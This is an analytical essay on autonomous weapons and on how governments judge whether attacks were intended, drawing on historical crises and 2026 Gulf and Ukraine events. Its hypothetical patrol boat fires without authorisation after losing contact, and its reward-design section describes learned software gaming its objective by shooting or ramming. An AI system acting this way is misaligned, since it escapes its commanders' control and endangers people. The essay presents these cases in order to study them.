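# Autonomous weapons and the problem of telling whether their actions were intended

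## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

An autonomous weapon is one that can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces already send drones into disputed seas and along contested borders, and they are giving those drones more freedom to act on their own. When a drone crosses a boundary or opens fire, the affected government has to work out whether the government that sent it intended this, because a deliberate attack may call for force, while a mistake may call for no more than a protest.

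In a hypothetical case, a state sends an armed, uncrewed patrol boat into water that it and a neighbouring state both claim. Software steers the boat, identifies other vessels and controls the gun. Some hours into the patrol, the boat loses contact with its base, then meets a ship of the neighbour's coastguard and fires on it. The neighbour's leaders know whose boat fired, but they do not know whether anyone intended the attack.

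The wishes of the government that owns the boat are linked, through its commanders, to what the boat does, which is linked in turn to what the neighbour's leaders conclude about that government. Either link can fail while the other holds. The government may have wanted the shot as a warning, and the neighbour may dismiss it as a software fault. Or the neighbour may prepare for war over a shot that nobody wanted.

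### From political guidance to the boat

Political guidance is what a government wants its forces to do and to avoid. In disputed places, it usually sets two competing aims. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a typical example: "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war."

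Such guidance reaches a ship through command and control, meaning the people, rules and communications by which commanders direct forces and learn what they have done. When the patrol boat's radio link fails, the base can no longer receive reports or issue a recall, which is an order that stops a force already sent out. For a while the owner's government may know less about the shooting than the neighbour does, and if the neighbour asks whether the attack was deliberate, officials may not know.

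Crewed ships lose contact too, so naval commanders have long told subordinates the purpose of an operation as well as their orders. Subordinates can then decide what to do when the orders do not fit events. Soldiers call this statement of purpose the commander's intent. Suppose a captain has orders to stop foreign government ships at a certain line, and meets a coastguard ship crossing it with a disabled fishing boat in tow. The order requires the captain to stop the ship, but the purpose, to uphold a claim without a fight, suggests letting it pass and recording the event.

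The patrol boat has only its standing instructions, the orders its commanders gave in advance for it to follow without further contact. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a machine will follow its programming even when the rules no longer make sense, and that no commander can foresee every situation a boat in contested water will meet. A government that relies on such machines in a crisis therefore limits its own options. In January 2021 they wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That part of their case is dated, since language models now interpret loosely worded instructions every day, though the software on a cheap weapon may not be able to.

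### How much the machine decides

An uncrewed system is any vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, including one that a person steers remotely. An autonomous system is an uncrewed system that chooses some of its own actions after launch, without a person approving each one.

If the patrol boat is under remote control, an operator ashore watches the video feed, steers, and fires. Under supervised autonomy, the boat steers and selects targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the boat does the same, but either nobody is watching or nobody can intervene.

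A weapon can shift between these arrangements during a single patrol. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes modern weapons as working along a continuum from remote control to full autonomy. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that the software carries out alone. Supervision also depends on a working radio link. If the link fails, a supervised boat must stop, go home or carry on alone, and somebody chose between these options before the boat left port. The patrol boat carried on, so although its owner may have sincerely described it as a supervised system, it was fully autonomous when it fired.

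Official definitions do not remove the difficulty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the United States, in submissions to the United Nations, has counted a weapon as lethal and autonomous if it can find, choose and attack its own targets "without further intervention by an operator". Critics object that this includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which nobody regards as new. The Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the directive leaves some doubt about what counts as appropriate, especially where an enemy is jamming communications. The patrol boat would be most likely to lose contact with its operators in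 those conditions.

### Unwanted actions and kinds of escalation

An unwanted action is one that the responsible commander or government did not want, and a machine can produce one without breaking down. In one version of the story, the boat malfunctions because a damaged sensor feeds it false readings, and its gun fires at a ship that has done nothing. In another version, the boat has standing instructions to return fire if another vessel shoots. The coastguard ship fires the usual warning shots across its bow, and the boat shoots back with every part working. Horowitz and Scharre are describing this second kind of case when they write of actions that are "not a malfunction" but differ from what a commander would have wanted a person to do in the same situation.

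Machine learning blurs the line somewhat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI system on border patrol that misinterprets warning shots as hostile and starts, or recommends, return fire. No component has failed, and no programmer wrote a rule telling the system to fire back at warning shots. The software learned from examples what counts as hostile, and learned it wrongly. Engineers could disagree about whether this is a malfunction. The neighbour has a more practical reason to care about the cause, because a broken sensor affects one boat, while every boat with the same software and instructions can be expected to respond to warning shots in the same way.

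Escalation means a conflict becoming more intense or more dangerous, and it does not require a shot. An uncrewed vehicle that merely strays over a border can raise tension and inflame public opinion. Analysts sort escalation by how it comes about:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a government's choice. The owner of the patrol boat wanted the coastguard ship hit and accepted the consequences.
- **Accidental escalation** follows from an accident or an event nobody planned, such as the shot from the boat with the damaged sensor.
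- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a planned action that provokes more than its author expected. The owner meant the boat to fire across the coastguard ship's bow and expected it to turn back. The neighbour sent a destroyer.

Writers do not always distinguish the last two. Horowitz and Scharre use "inadvertent war" broadly, for a war that starts through accident or misunderstanding. The boat that answers warning shots is also hard to classify. The result looks accidental because nobody planned that particular shot. But somebody did plan to send an armed machine with a return-fire rule into disputed water, and the result is inadvertent if that decision counts as the action. The classification affects where one looks for a remedy, because better engineering would not have helped if the trouble lay in the decision to send the boat.

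All these labels describe what happened on the owner's side, but the neighbour has to choose among them using whatever evidence it can get from outside.

### The signalling problem as Horowitz and Scharre put it

States use military forces to send signals, which are actions or statements meant to tell another state what the sender intends or will tolerate. Patrols through disputed water and shots across a ship's bow are both signals. A signal works only if the other state believes that someone meant it.

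Horowitz and Scharre argue that autonomous systems endanger this belief. If such a system fires on a country's forces, that country may be unable to tell whether the other side's political leaders were sending a message or the shot was an accident. When the machine does exactly what its commanders want, the adversary may still doubt it, knowing that commanders control these machines imperfectly. So even a government that has its boats under firm control may find that nobody takes its warnings seriously.

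They concede that this is "not a novel problem", because nations may also not know whether an adversary's human forces are following their leaders' guidance. They say the difficulty of recalling forces is not new either. In the War of 1812, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled too slowly to reach them in time.

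They argue that autonomy adds another uncertainty, because observers may doubt whether the machine's action matches "any human's intended action". When a crewed ship opens fire, the neighbour usually asks who intended the shot, which might have been the president, an admiral or a captain who had lost his temper. With the patrol boat, it also has to ask whether anyone intended it. This difference is real but smaller than it first appears, because human crews also fire by accident or hit ships they have misidentified, and nobody intends those results either.

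The 2021 report bases this extra doubt on reasoning, not measurement. It says only that autonomous systems "could complicate" a familiar difficulty, and it proposes confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, hotlines and rules of encounter that lower the risk of war by mistake. How much autonomy adds to the ordinary uncertainty about human forces is an empirical question that reasoning alone cannot settle.

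### Machines already in the field

When Horowitz and Scharre wrote, weapons that chose human targets by themselves were mostly a prospect. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test two years earlier in which Ukrainian forces sent out drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave this account at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar without an operator connection or video feed. People later surveyed the area with ordinary drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

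The evidence for this is thin. It rests on the account of one drone maker, and observers inferred the deaths afterwards because the machines sent back no pictures. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Some later writing omits these reservations. For example, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which argues for a treaty, treats the killings as fact. They are plausible, and the technology is within reach, but they have only been reported, not confirmed.

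The test also raises a smaller version of the patrol boat question. Ukraine undoubtedly wanted to hit Russian soldiers, but it is less clear whether its government wanted to hit them in this way. Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets in the final stage of an attack without human involvement, and officials at the same press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the government approved an exception or somebody went ahead without one.

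A Russian strike on 6 July 2026 left better physical evidence. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and three civilians died. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency story based on reporting by the *New York Times*. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a commercial Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software that they could still read. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but they had hardware and code to examine, which nobody has produced for the Bakhmut test. The drone's operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks and had no link to it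 during the flight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that they "selected a target category, not a victim". The attack on the petrol station was therefore deliberate, but the drone apparently hit the wall by accident.

The United States is reorganising its forces to use far more of these machines. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would join the 11 existing combatant commands, which are headquarters responsible for particular regions or tasks. The last new one was Space Command in 2019 (Reuters, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to establish the command and is aiming for 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An interim team named Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Each armed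 service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology in a bid to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the official announcement, reports that the department says it has also delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. These figures show the scale of the change but little about how much the machines will decide, because the budget includes defences against other countries' drones and Hegseth's phrase "autonomous and robotic"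 also covers remotely piloted drones. Small Wars Journal reports that under current American concepts of operation, AI may help to detect, identify and rank targets, but a person still decides whether to attack.

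## How states judge whether a human force followed its government's orders

Governments had to guess at the purpose behind an attack long before weapons could choose their own targets. Suppose a crewed patrol boat in disputed water fires on a neighbour's coastguard. The president may have ordered the shot that morning, approved standing instructions a year ago and not thought about them since, or had nothing to do with it. The neighbour cannot question the captain or read the orders, so it has to infer the purpose from what the boat did, what else was happening at the time, and how the other government behaves afterwards.

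### The clues

Governments seldom explain in public how they reach such a judgement, but the same few clues recur in their statements and in histories of past crises. A clue is useful if it turns up more often after ordered attacks than after unordered ones. Imagine that the neighbour thinks an order as likely as not, and that 80 per cent of ordered attacks involve several boats while only 20 per cent of unordered ones do. If several boats fire, the odds that somebody ordered it rise to four to one. If the two percentages were equal, the neighbour would learn nothing by counting boats. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind, but the comparison shows why each of these clues carries weight:

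- Scale and repetition. One captain may lose his temper, but ten captains are unlikely to lose theirs in the same hour. A force that attacks day after day also needs fuel, ammunition and targets, which usually come from a headquarters. And a government that knew nothing of the first attack has normally heard about it by the third.
- The rank needed to authorise the weapon. A sentry can fire a rifle without asking anyone, whereas most armed forces reserve long-range missiles for senior officers. A missile launch therefore suggests a decision higher up, provided the observer knows the other side's rules and the rules have not changed since the war began.
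- Timing against diplomacy. An attack that wrecks talks the government seemed to want may be the work of a unit that had not heard about them, or of an officer who had. This clue is weak by itself, because governments also attack during talks to improve their terms.
- Intercepted communications. A recording of the order to fire is close to direct proof, and so is a recording of a furious headquarters demanding to know who fired. States rarely publish such recordings, since doing so would reveal which channels they can hear. Silence on the radio proves little, because the order may have gone out months earlier.
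- Whether the action stops. A government that did not want an attack has every reason to halt it. If it promises to do so and the attacks go on, either the promise was false or the government cannot enforce it.
- Apology, compensation or punishment afterwards. These cost a government pride, money or a useful officer. One that got the attack it wanted would rather not pay, so an expensive gesture is better evidence than a statement of regret.

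The clues in the last group can conflict. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States expressed regret and, eight years later, agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. But it did not punish the captain, who received a medal for his service, and many Iranians have never accepted that the attack was a mistake.

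The clues also arrive at different times. Leaders know within minutes what kind of weapon hit them, but an apology may take a week and compensation several years. They often have to decide on the first day whether to retaliate.

### Why rivals look more united than they are

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know from daily experience how muddled their own government can be, but with a rival they see mostly the results and are tempted to fit them into a plan. This error is especially harmful when the rival government is divided. If its foreign ministry offers talks while its army attacks, observers suspect a trick, though the ministry and the army may simply disagree. Jervis drew his evidence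 from diplomatic history, so he could show that governments tend to make this error but not how often they make it.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that results may not reflect a plan, because governments consist of large organisations that act mostly by routine. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the patterns they used at home, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs. Allison attributed the layout to routine, but an observer looking for a purpose might conclude that the Soviet government wanted the United States to find the missiles. On Allison's view, an observer should ask which organisation fired and what its manuals require before asking what the government hoped to achieve.

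Neither routine nor muddle covers the officer who knows what the government wants and does something else. For that, scholars of civil-military relations borrow principal-agent theory from economics. A principal, such as a company's owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may have different wishes. Peter Feaver applied this to civilian leaders and their armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). In its simplest form, an officer ignores guidance when

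b > p × c

where b is what the officer gains by ignoring it, p is the chance that the leaders find out and act, and c is the cost of the punishment. Leaders can raise p by watching more closely, though close supervision slows a force down and irritates good officers. War tends to lower p, because headquarters lose contact with their units and governments hesitate to punish men who are fighting for them. The inequality also shows why outsiders take an interest in punishment. A government that says an officer disobeyed, and then does nothing about it, has made the next act of disobedience cheaper.

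Feaver was writing about the United States, where the law makes clear who the principal is, but in some states this is disputed.

### Cuba, Hormuz and the Black Sea

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet anti-aircraft battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President Kennedy and his advisers took this for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. They had reason to, since such missiles need trained crews and a chain of command, and Moscow had hardened its terms that morning.

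They were wrong. According to accounts that Soviet officers gave decades later, two generals in Cuba, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, ordered the launch after failing to reach their commander. The Soviet defence minister told the force that it had acted too hastily. Khrushchev seems to have been confused, because the next day he wrote to Fidel Castro as if Cubans had shot down the plane. Kennedy's group had agreed earlier in the week to bomb a missile site if a U-2 was lost, but Kennedy put the attack off out of caution, not because anyone in the room had worked out what had happened. On the same day, another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigation error, and the Soviets had to decide what Washington meant by it.

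President Trump made the opposite guess in 2019. On 20 June, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down an RQ-4, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump told reporters that he found it hard to believe the act was intentional, and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it. Iran's behaviour afterwards suggested otherwise. The Guard's commander publicly called the shot a clear message to the United States, and Iran displayed the wreckage and did not apologise. A government can adopt a subordinate's act after the event, so these responses did not prove that Tehran had ordered the launch beforehand. But Trump's reading was also convenient, because a blunder by an unknown general is easier to leave unanswered than a government's decision. He approved strikes on Iran that day and then called them off.

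The tendency Jervis described, then, weakens when leaders want a reason for restraint. Britain may have had a similar motive in 2022. On 29 September a Russian Su-27 fighter released a missile over the Black Sea near a British Rivet Joint, an aircraft that collects electronic signals. Russia blamed a technical malfunction. The British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament in October that his department had analysed the incident and agreed, and that he did not consider it a deliberate escalation.

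A year later the BBC gave a different account, citing Western defence sources who knew of intercepted Russian communications. A ground controller had said something like "you have the target", and the pilot took this as permission to fire. His first missile missed, and a second fell from the wing. The pilot of the other Russian fighter had not understood the words as an order and swore at him. If this account is right, the pilot fired deliberately because he wrongly believed he had been ordered to, and nobody disobeyed. The intercepts would have shown the British government that Russia had not decided to shoot down a British plane with up to 30 people aboard, and that was enough for it to leave the malfunction story unchallenged. A government's public statements about an attacker's intentions are therefore an unreliable guide to what it believes.

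### Iran's thirty-one commands

The 2026 war in the Gulf raised the same problem on a far larger scale. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Arab Gulf states, several of which host American bases. Some landed in Oman and Qatar, which had been mediating on Iran's behalf.

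Most of these weapons belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, a force separate from Iran's regular army. The Guard controls the ballistic missiles and many of the bomb-carrying drones, and it answered only to Khamenei, as Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) explains. Khamenei, the Guard's principal in Feaver's terms, was dead. The elected president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke to foreign governments on Iran's behalf but had never commanded the Guard.

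After watching the United States topple Saddam Hussein in Iraq, the Guard's planners had developed what they called mosaic defence, a system meant to keep fighting after losing its central command. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, dates the system's announcement to 2005 and credits General Mohammad Ali Jafari, who later led the Guard. *Iran's chain-of-command in chaos?* (Hilotin, 2026) dates the reorganisation to 2008, when the Guard split into 31 provincial commands, each able to fight without orders from Tehran. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, describes each command as self-sustaining, with its own intelligence staff, supplies, and stocks of missiles and drones. Each also has authority to act on general instructions that Tehran issued in advance.

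It is less certain that this structure explains the attacks on the Gulf. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, told RFE/RL that the structure exists to help provincial Guard units and their militia defend against an invading army. Firing a ballistic missile at Abu Dhabi is a different task, and the Guard has traditionally kept its longer-range missiles in a national branch, the Aerospace Force. Outsiders do not know how far that branch had delegated launch decisions to local crews.

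### What Iranian leaders said

On 1 March drones hit the Omani port of Duqm. One struck a building housing foreign workers, injuring one, and debris from another fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about it the same day. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said. He added that the armed forces had already been told to be careful about their targets, but that military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He had also told his counterparts in Oman and Qatar that Iran did not seek a confrontation with its neighbours, according to Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026).

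This was an unusual admission for a foreign minister, and it deserves some belief because it told Iran's enemies that their strikes had damaged its command and control. But Arab Times noted at once that the explanation could also serve as an excuse and a way to calm angry neighbours. On the same day, in a post quoted by To Vima (2026), Araghchi boasted that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" let Iran decide when and how the war would end. The statements can both be true, since a force can be built to survive isolation and then be isolated. But they left the Gulf governments with Araghchi describing the same arrangement as both a misfortune and a strength.

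The attacks also continued. Iran International reported that a drone hit a fuel tank at Duqm on 3 March. The next day Araghchi gave Qatar's prime minister a different defence, that Iran had aimed its missiles at American interests and not at Qatar. Doha rejected this, according to Reuters' *Iran FM says strikes targeted US, not Qatar; Doha rejects claim* (2026).

On 7 March Pezeshkian went further and apologised on television to the countries that Iran had attacked. Azmi (2026) observed in *Why did Iran's president apologise?* that states rarely apologise during a war and that leaders usually express only "regret". Pezeshkian's explanation resembled Araghchi's, in that he said the armed forces had acted on their own initiative because their commanders were dead. He announced that the three-man council then leading the country had told them to stop attacking neighbours unless attacks on Iran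 came from those countries' territory. This exception was large, because the neighbours host American bases and Iran could always say that an attack had come from one of them.

The public apology lost most of its value as evidence within hours, although by the standard of the clues an apology from a head of government at war ought to count for a lot. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) reports that Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the judiciary chief and another member of the council, declared that intense attacks would continue on points in the region used by the enemy. The speaker of parliament, himself a former Guard general, said that the defence policy followed the late supreme leader's guidance. Iran's mission to the United Nations suggested, without evidence, that American electronic defences might have diverted weapons on to non-military sites.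 The security chief, Ali Larijani, insisted that the leaders did not disagree.

Missiles and drones hit Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates that same Saturday (L'Orient Today, *UAE targeted by new drones and missiles despite Iranian president's apology*, 2026). By Sunday Pezeshkian was saying that the enemy had misinterpreted him. Hardliners in Tehran had accused him of weakness (The New Arab, *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*, 2026), which at least shows that the apology did him some political harm.

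### How the Gulf states and the United States read it

The Gulf governments did not accept that Iran had lost control of its forces, and declined to argue about it. Qatar took remarks by Araghchi as suggesting investigations or joint teams to look into the attacks. Qatar's spokesman, Majed Al Ansari, replied that the matter was very simple and that Iran needed to take "a clear decision" to stop, according to *Advisor to Prime Minister* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Five drones had attacked Qatar the day before. The response was reasonable from Qatar's position, because even if an inquiry had established which unit fired and on whose authority, Qatar would still have had to shoot down any further drones.

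Anwar Gargash, diplomatic adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, treated Iran's attacks as a strategy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Anwar Gargash* (2026), recorded on 17 March, he said his country had counted 2,001 missiles and drones so far. He estimated that only 7 to 15 per cent of what Iran hit was connected with American or military interests, and that the rest included airports, apartment buildings and oil facilities. He thought Iran wanted to cause regional chaos and raise the price of oil so that the Gulf states would press Washington to end the war. When asked whether the government in Tehran was unified or fractured, he said he was careful not to "pontificate" on Iran's internal workings, but his account assumed that somebody in Tehran was directing the strategy.

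American officials, who had set out to break Iran's command, were more ready to believe that it had broken down. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the opening strikes had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to OPB's *Hegseth* (2026). Two days later, in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Hegseth compared Iran to a football team that had "scripted the first 20 plays of a game" and could no longer get into a huddle to call the next one. Both men had an interest in describing their own campaign as a success. Neither drew the conclusion that an attack that cuts a force off from its headquarters also prevents it from receiving an order to stop.

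Trump took Pezeshkian's apology as a sign that Iran was backing down under bombardment, not as evidence about who had given the orders, and warned that Iran would be hit "very hard" that day. The Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reported that the continuing fire indicated that Iran's political leaders did not fully command the armed forces, which was closer to what Pezeshkian had said.

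### The case for central planning

Mardo Soghom makes the fullest case for the rival reading, that Iran's leadership controlled the strikes throughout, in *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026), published by the Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to the Islamic Republic. On the first day of the war Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the Emirates, and within hours it had also attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait. Soghom argues that disorganised units would have launched sporadically, and he notes that Tehran had threatened a regional war for some time. He also points out that the Guard lost still more commanders between 28 February and 7 March, and reasons that if the leadership could order a halt on 7 March, it must have had control all along. He suspects that Iran was running short of launchers and wanted to present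 this as restraint.

Gargash made a similar argument in April, in remarks reported by The National (2026). He pointed to the launch sites and fortifications Iran had built and called the assault "a premeditated plan, not a decision made in 24 or 48 hours". By then his country's air defences had intercepted 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones.

The evidence for advance planning is strong, but it does not show that anyone was in control once the war had begun. Hegseth's comparison to a football team illustrates why. A headquarters can choose the targets, distribute the missiles and write the instructions in peacetime, then lose contact on the first morning, and the opening salvo will look the same as if a general were giving orders by telephone. The scale of an attack is normally a good clue to central control because isolated units do not act in concert by chance, but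 units following the same script can do so without further orders. Soghom's inference from 7 March is weaker than the rest of his case because the attacks continued after Pezeshkian announced the halt, so the leadership may not have had control on that day either.

A better test is whether the force adapts to events that instructions written in advance could not have covered. In mid-March the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that published daily assessments of the fighting, reported that Iran was letting certain tankers bound for China and India pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and had permitted two particular Indian-flagged gas carriers to sail. Crews could have spared Chinese trade under a general instruction, but to let through two named ships, somebody had to be in touch with the units along the strait, at least by then. The institute also noted that veteran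 Guard commanders, including Jafari, dominated the reported inner circle of the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

Other evidence in the same assessment suggests looser control. A senior Israeli officer had reported desertions and missile crews refusing orders, though Israel had obvious reasons to say so. An alliance of Iraqi militias claimed to have attacked enemy bases elsewhere in the region. If so, Iran did not fire everything the Gulf states attributed to it.

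Even the number of launches is hard to interpret. Caine reported on 4 March that Iran was firing 86 per cent fewer ballistic missiles and 73 per cent fewer attack drones than on the first day. In peacetime such a fall would suggest that the government had called its forces off, but American and Israeli aircraft were destroying the launchers, which could also explain it.

Most likely, Iran's leaders planned before the war to hit the Gulf states and gave units the authority to do it, and at least part of the force then carried on without much direction for some days after 28 February. Araghchi's claim about isolated units may therefore accurately describe 1 March and still be a poor excuse, because somebody had written the units' instructions. It is unclear whether those instructions included Oman. bne IntelliNews' *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* mentions analysts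 who speculated that a regional command had struck the port on pre-written orders.

### Oman again in July

By summer it was harder to excuse attacks as the work of a leaderless force. Iran had a supreme leader again, and in June it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States, although by July the two were exchanging strikes. On 11 July Araghchi met Omani officials in Muscat to discuss the security of the Strait of Hormuz. Reports of Iranian strikes in Oman followed within a day, and Hilotin asked whether a single chain of command was coordinating the diplomacy and the attacks. Al Bawaba's *Why did Iran bomb Its friend Oman for the first time?* (2026) says that, by Oman's account, drones were hitting sites in Musandam, the province overlooking the strait, during the talks. The headline is wrong about the first time, since drones had hit Duqm in March. Xinhua's *Oman summons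 Iranian ambassador over drone attacks* (2026) reports that Oman summoned the ambassador and protested over attacks in Musandam and in Al Wusta, the province that contains Duqm.

This time the Guard claimed the strike on Duqm. *IRGC says it struck US naval logistical support centers in Oman* (Israel National News, 2026) quotes the Guard describing a "heavy and surprise attack" on facilities that served American warships, the third phase of its response to the United States. Numbered phases imply a campaign plan and central direction, so the Guard's leaders almost certainly intended this attack. The timing doesn't show whether Araghchi knew of it when he began negotiating in Muscat. He may have been providing cover, or the Guard may not have cared what he was negotiating. Jervis would expect Oman to suspect the first, but Guard commanders have a long record of ignoring the foreign ministry,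 which makes the second at least as plausible.

The July claim also casts some doubt on Araghchi's account of the March attack. He said Iran had not chosen to hit the port, but four months later the Guard regarded it as a proper target, and may have done so all along.

### Cut-off units and autonomous machines

A missile crew that has lost contact with Tehran and is working from general instructions is much like the patrol boat after its radio link fails. Nobody can recall either of them, and their instructions may not cover how to treat a neighbour that is mediating. A government that says "we did not choose this" may be sincere, but it leaves out the choice that mattered, which was to send out a force that could keep acting on general instructions after losing contact.

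The Iranian case is the closest of the human cases to an autonomous system because the units, if Araghchi described them accurately, were meant to work without correction. The Soviet generals in Cuba and the Russian pilot over the Black Sea each made a decision about a particular aircraft, and with better communications a superior could have corrected them. Araghchi's statement also shows how a government might one day explain the conduct of its machines, though the reaction in Doha and Abu Dhabi suggests that the victims would have little interest in that explanation.

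The parallel fails in several places because the people in a cut-off unit have judgment and motives of their own. A crew commander who hears on the radio that the president has apologised to the neighbours can hold fire, even though no order has reached him. He may also understand without being told that Oman is a special case. The refusals and desertions that the Israeli officer described, if they happened, are a check that standing instructions do not contain. Human crews can also make matters worse. A commander whose leader has just been killed may want revenge and interpret his instructions as broadly as possible, whereas a machine has no desire for revenge and no career to protect. Principal-agent theory depends on what the agent wants and fears, so it explains little about software that does what its programmers specified in circumstances they did not foresee.

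People also leave evidence of their intentions. When Iranian warplanes entered Qatar's airspace in March, Qatari authorities contacted the pilots before shooting the aircraft down, according to Aaj News' *Qatar denies Iran's claim it captured three fighter pilots* (2026). A pilot can answer a challenge, turn away, or ignore it, and each response is evidence of what the pilot intends. After a war, officers can testify, as the Soviet generals' colleagues did about Cuba, and a government can put someone on trial. Much of this evidence is missing when nobody is aboard.

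Thirty-one commanders will read the same general instruction somewhat differently, so if they all attack the same kind of target, an observer can reasonably suspect that they had specific orders. But thirty-one autonomous boats running the same software might all attack that kind of target because of a single mistake.

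## Where the link between commander and machine weakens

Suppose the president orders the navy to defend the country's claim to a disputed shoal without starting a war. Before an autonomous patrol boat can act on that order, staff officers must turn it into rules, engineers must turn the rules into software, and an operator must choose the day's settings. Once the boat sails, only a radio link connects it to anyone who knows what the president meant.

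Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over an autonomous weapon into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict what the weapon will do where it is sent, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it does something else. The harm it can do before someone corrects it depends on its task and on how long the correction takes. A faulty toaster only burns some bread, but an armed boat that malfunctions twelve hours from port can attack several ships before anyone corrects it.

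### Turning guidance into rules

The naval staff turns the president's sentence into rules of engagement, which state when a force may fire. The rules might require the boat to warn any foreign government vessel that crosses a certain line, follow it, and fire only if the vessel fires first. Engineers then have to define every term as something sensors can detect. "Fires first" might become a muzzle flash followed by a splash within 200 metres. A warning shot across the bow also fits that definition. The staff officer knew that coastguards fire warning shots and would have said so if asked, but the engineer asked only for a distance.

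With machine learning, the engineers write an objective instead, a score that the software learns to raise over many simulated patrols. Imagine that they award 10 points for each intruder that turns back, and deduct 50 for shooting first and 100 for losing the boat. If the software estimates the chance that an approaching ship will sink the boat at p, and expects that shooting first would prevent this, it scores better by shooting whenever

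100 × p > 50

or in other words whenever it thinks an attack more likely than not. Nobody in the government decided that an even chance of losing an empty boat justifies shooting at a coastguard ship. An engineer decided it by choosing two numbers, which might have been sensible for a ship with forty sailors aboard. The software may also discover ways to score that nobody considered. It could turn intruders back by steering straight at them, for example, if the engineers set no penalty for near-collisions.

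### What testing can cover

Testers must judge whether the finished software is safe enough to send to sea. If an encounter varies in ten respects, such as the weather, the light and the type of vessel, and each can take five values, there are almost ten million combinations, so testers can try only a sample. They need about 3,000 trials without an unwanted shot to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such shots is below one in a thousand encounters. A fleet with ten thousand encounters a year could meet that standard and still fire almost ten unwanted shots.

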